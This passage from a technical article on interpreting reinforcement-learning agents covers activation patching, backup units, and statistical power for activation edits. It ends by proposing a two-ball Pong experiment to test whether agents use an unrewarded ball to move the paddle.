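Comparing removal with restoration can reveal a backup. The researcher takes two frames, one where the agent moves up and one where it stays still. Removal copies a unit's value from the "stay" frame into the "up" frame, and restoration copies the unit's value from the "up" frame into the "stay" frame.

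Suppose one agent stores the gap in two units and acts on the larger value. Another agent moves up only if one unit signals that the ball is above the paddle and a second signals that the ball is approaching, so it acts on the smaller value. In both agents, each unit holds 3 in the "up" frame and 0 in the "stay" frame.

| Agent | Remove one unit | Restore one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the larger value | max(0, 3) = 3, still moves up | max(3, 0) = 3, moves up |
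| Acts on the smaller value | min(0, 3) = 0, stays still | min(3, 0) = 0, still stays still |

Removal misses both copies in the first agent, while restoration misses both units in the second. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the same two kinds of circuit to show that restoration is not simply the reverse of removal.

If restoring a unit brings back the behavior but removing it changes nothing, the researcher should suspect that another unit serves as a backup and remove both together. Removing both in the first agent gives max(0, 0) = 0, so the agent stays still.

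In a large network, the difficulty is finding the partner. *Copy Suppression* (2023) offers a way to rank the candidates. Let *x* be a later component's contribution to the output before the removal and *y* its contribution afterwards. Its share of the repair is

(*y* − *x*) / Σ(*yᵢ* − *xᵢ*)

where the sum covers all later components. If three components change by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the first accounts for half of the repair and is the best one to remove alongside the target. Removing two components usually does more damage than removing one, so the researcher should also pair the target with randomly chosen partners.

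*Causal Interventions*, a set of notes on these methods, likewise recommends paired removal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the effect should also appear in examples the researcher didn't use to find the circuit.

### Necessary and sufficient

Removing a component's information tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Either result can show that an agent uses a variable, but a component can be sufficient without being necessary. In the agent with two copies of the gap, restoring either copy brings the behaviour back, but removing only one doesn't stop the behaviour because the other copy remains.

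Sufficiency is easier to show near the output. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a late component's activation, copied from a successful run, already contains the results of all the earlier steps. Restoring it can bring back the behaviour even if those earlier steps did most of the computation.

An input can also affect an agent's next move without being necessary for its success. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, blurred the stored images that four navigation agents use as visual memory. They report that one agent, AwareVLN, changed its predicted moves less than another, NaVILA. But with 90% of the images blurred, AwareVLN's success rate fell more, from 58.2% to 15.7%, compared with a fall from 50.0% to 14.2% for NaVILA. Makowski and colleagues suggest that success depends more on how well an agent recovers using its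 other inputs.

Wulff and Cangelosi make a similar distinction for robot instructions. A change in wording can alter a model's internal computation and predicted movement even if the model could finish the task from its camera images alone. Researchers therefore need to say whether a feature was necessary for the next action or for the whole task.

### Rare states, reward estimates and memory

A feature that matters only occasionally can look unused when results are averaged. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) cites work by Jenner and colleagues on the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They found that its network encodes the best move several turns ahead but depends on this information only in certain positions.

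In Pong, an agent might use the ball's coming bounce only on the 5% of frames where the ball will bounce. An edit that always worked on those frames and never on others would have an average effect of 5%. The researcher should therefore choose frames on which the candidate variables predict different moves. This choice should come before seeing any results, because searching the results for a group of frames where the edit worked would nearly always find one.

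A feature may also affect only the agent's estimate of future reward. In the A2C and PPO agents of Beylier and colleagues, the action scores and the reward estimate come from the same layer of 512 units, where the attention profile starts. A researcher can tell which output a feature affects by recording both after each edit. If the reward estimate changes and the action probabilities don't, the agent uses the feature to judge its situation but not to choose that move. The estimate can influence training, so the feature may still have shaped the policy earlier.

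If a feature affects the agent through memory, editing what the network computes from the current frame may miss that effect. The researcher can remove the ball from a few frames, so that only the memory carries its position, and then edit the memory. If the paddle moves toward the edited position, the agent uses the remembered position. An edit of the same size in a random direction would help rule out the possibility that the paddle moved only because the ball was missing.

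### How many edits are enough

Suppose that an edit to the ball's landing point works in 7.1% of 200 attempts, and edits in random directions work in 5% of another 200. The gap is 2.1 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.071 × 0.929 / 200 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.6 to 6.8 points, so the result shows nothing. It is consistent with no effect and with an edit that works more than twice as often as a random one.

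The number of edits needed in each group, *n*, depends on the two true success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For rates of 7.1% and 5%, *n* is about 2,020, ten times as many as in the example.

This assumes that the edits are independent, but results from frames of the same game are likely to be correlated. If each game supplies 20 frames and their results have a correlation of 0.1, the number of edits needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 5,850 in each group. More edits to one agent can't show that other agents trained the same way use the feature.

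Searching for the best strength, as Taufeeque and colleagues did, can also make a useless edit look effective. If 20 useless edits each had a true success rate of 5%, and each was tested on its own 200 frames, the best would typically score about 8%, so chance alone could produce the 7.1% in the example. Researchers should choose the strength on one set of frames, measure the effect on another, and run the same search for the random directions.

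With enough edits, finding no effect is also informative. If each group succeeds in 5% of 2,000 attempts, the 95% interval for the gap is about ±1.4 points, so the researcher can rule out a larger average effect on frames of that kind.

### Studies that come close to combining the methods

Several studies use parts of both methods, but none of those below profiles an agent's attention to a variable and then edits that variable inside the same agent.

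Makowski and colleagues come closest to testing whether an agent uses a highlighted feature. They mapped which image regions and words affected navigation agents, then edited the agents' activations. In one agent, they strengthened units associated with "left" and weakened those associated with "right", which increased left turns by 7.8% and reduced right turns by 3.0%. In another, adding a vector raised the share of decisions with written reasoning from 3% to 100%, while with a random vector of the same strength the share was 1.6%. But they didn't choose a highlighted object and edit the agent's internal value for its position. Their maps covered objects, words and remembered images, while their edits targeted directions of movement and whether the agent reasoned in writing.

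*OGAM* (2026) calculates the share of a robot policy's attention that falls on each object and tracks that share through a task. The method is similar to an attention profile, but is meant to monitor whether the robot attends to the objects named in its instruction.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) combines probes, edits and attention analysis on Pong and Breakout, but it studies world models, which predict how a game will continue and don't choose the moves. In Breakout, shifting one model's activations along probe directions changed its predictions, and the size of the change had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the size of the shift. This correlation doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place.

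As of December 2026, the combination that Beylier and colleagues suggested therefore seems to remain untested.

### A proposed experiment with two balls

The proposed experiment below uses the two-ball Pong game of Beylier and colleagues, in which agents kept attending to a second ball that earned them nothing. It would test whether those agents use the second ball's position to move the paddle.

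The game suits this test because its code supplies exact positions. The agents also see only four frames at a time and have no other memory, so they can't recover an old value from an earlier step. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the heights of balls 1 and 2 above the agent's paddle.

1. **Record attention.** Train 20 agents on the distractor version, where only ball 1 counts, and 20 on the dual version, where both balls count. Save each agent 30 times during training and calculate its attention profile on the same frames each time.
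2. **Train the probes.** For each saved network, train linear probes for *g*₁ and *g*₂, along with separate validation probes.
3. **Edit one offset.** Change *g*₂ while holding *g*₁ constant, then do the reverse.
4. **Move the ball in the game.** Shift ball 2 by the same distance in all four frames, leaving everything else in place, and compare the agent's response with its response to the edit.

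Ordinary games would be poor training data for the probes. The balls start in the centre and move in opposite vertical directions at the same speed, so at first their heights are mirror images, and a probe could predict ball 2's height from ball 1's. The program also keeps the opponent's paddle level with ball 1, which creates the same problem. The researcher should therefore place the balls and paddles independently. *CITRIS* (2022) describes a Pong dataset built in a similar way, in which the program intervenes on one randomly chosen quantity, such as a ball or paddle position, at about two thirds of steps.

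The edit also has to keep the two offsets apart. If **p**₁ and **p**₂ are the probes' weights, the researcher first removes from **p**₂ the part that lies along **p**₁:

**q** = **p**₂ − **p**₁ · (**p**₁ · **p**₂) / |**p**₁|²

**h**′ = **h** + Δ · **q** / |**q**|²

This edit changes the reading for *g*₂ by Δ and leaves the reading for *g*₁ unchanged. For example, if **p**₁ = (1, 0) and **p**₂ = (1, 1), the edit adds (0, Δ). The smallest edit based on **p**₂ alone would add (Δ/2, Δ/2), which would also change the reading for *g*₁ by Δ/2.

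The best place for the edit is probably the last convolutional layer. In the 512-unit layer just before the outputs, a fixed edit would change any given action's score by the same amount on every frame, so it couldn't show, for instance, that an agent follows ball 2 only when ball 1 is far away.

In the main test, both balls approach the agent at the same horizontal distance. Ball 1 is level with the paddle, and ball 2 is 10 pixels above it. Ball 1 rises in half of the frames and falls in the other half. The researcher changes *g*₂ from +10 to −10. An agent that uses ball 2 should become more likely to move down.

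Two positive controls show whether the method can detect use at all: editing *g*₁ in the same agents, and editing *g*₂ in agents from the dual version. If neither edit moves the paddle, the experiment is undecided. Otherwise, and provided that the *g*₂ edit passes its checks, the results for the distractor agents have these meanings:

| Edit to *g*₂ | Moving ball 2 in the game | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
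| paddle follows | paddle follows | the agent uses the unrewarded ball |
| no effect | no effect | the agent attends to the ball, with no use detected |
| no effect | paddle follows | the ball matters through another variable or pathway |
| paddle follows | no effect | the edit probably created the effect |

To conclude that the agent attends to the second ball but doesn't use it, the researcher would need to make enough edits to rule out any meaningful effect, and repeat the test on other kinds of frame.

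If the paddle follows the real ball but not the edit, the agent may be mistaking ball 2 for ball 1. The probe for *g*₁ can test this. If its reading changes when only ball 2 moves, the network is mixing up the two balls.

Moving the ball is necessary because agents that use different cues can behave identically in ordinary play. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with two agents in a maze. One had trained only in mazes where a reward on the left came with a sand floor and a reward on the right came with grass, while the other had trained on all four combinations. Both found the reward in mazes with the usual pairings, but the researchers could tell them apart by changing the reward's location and the floor independently. With the reward on the left, an agent that followed only the floor would go left every time in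 the usual mazes, but only half the time when the floor was random.

### What the experiment would cost

Labels take almost no effort to get in this game, but for a robot's camera images, researchers would need segmentation software or manual labelling. They also must be able to read and change the agent's activations, which moving the ball in the game doesn't require.

The probes need retraining at every checkpoint because training can change how the network stores an offset, and an old probe might then fail even though the network still encodes it. Saving 40 agents 30 times each produces 1,200 networks. Each network needs an editing probe and a validation probe for each of two offsets, for a total of 4,800 probes for a single layer. Testing four kinds of edit 2,000 times each on every network takes 9.6 million partial runs, which is manageable for a network this small.

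That many tests would also produce about 60 false positives at the usual 5% threshold, even if no agent used the second ball. So the researchers should specify in advance that the main test covers only the finished agents, and use the earlier checkpoints to study whether attention and use rise and fall together.
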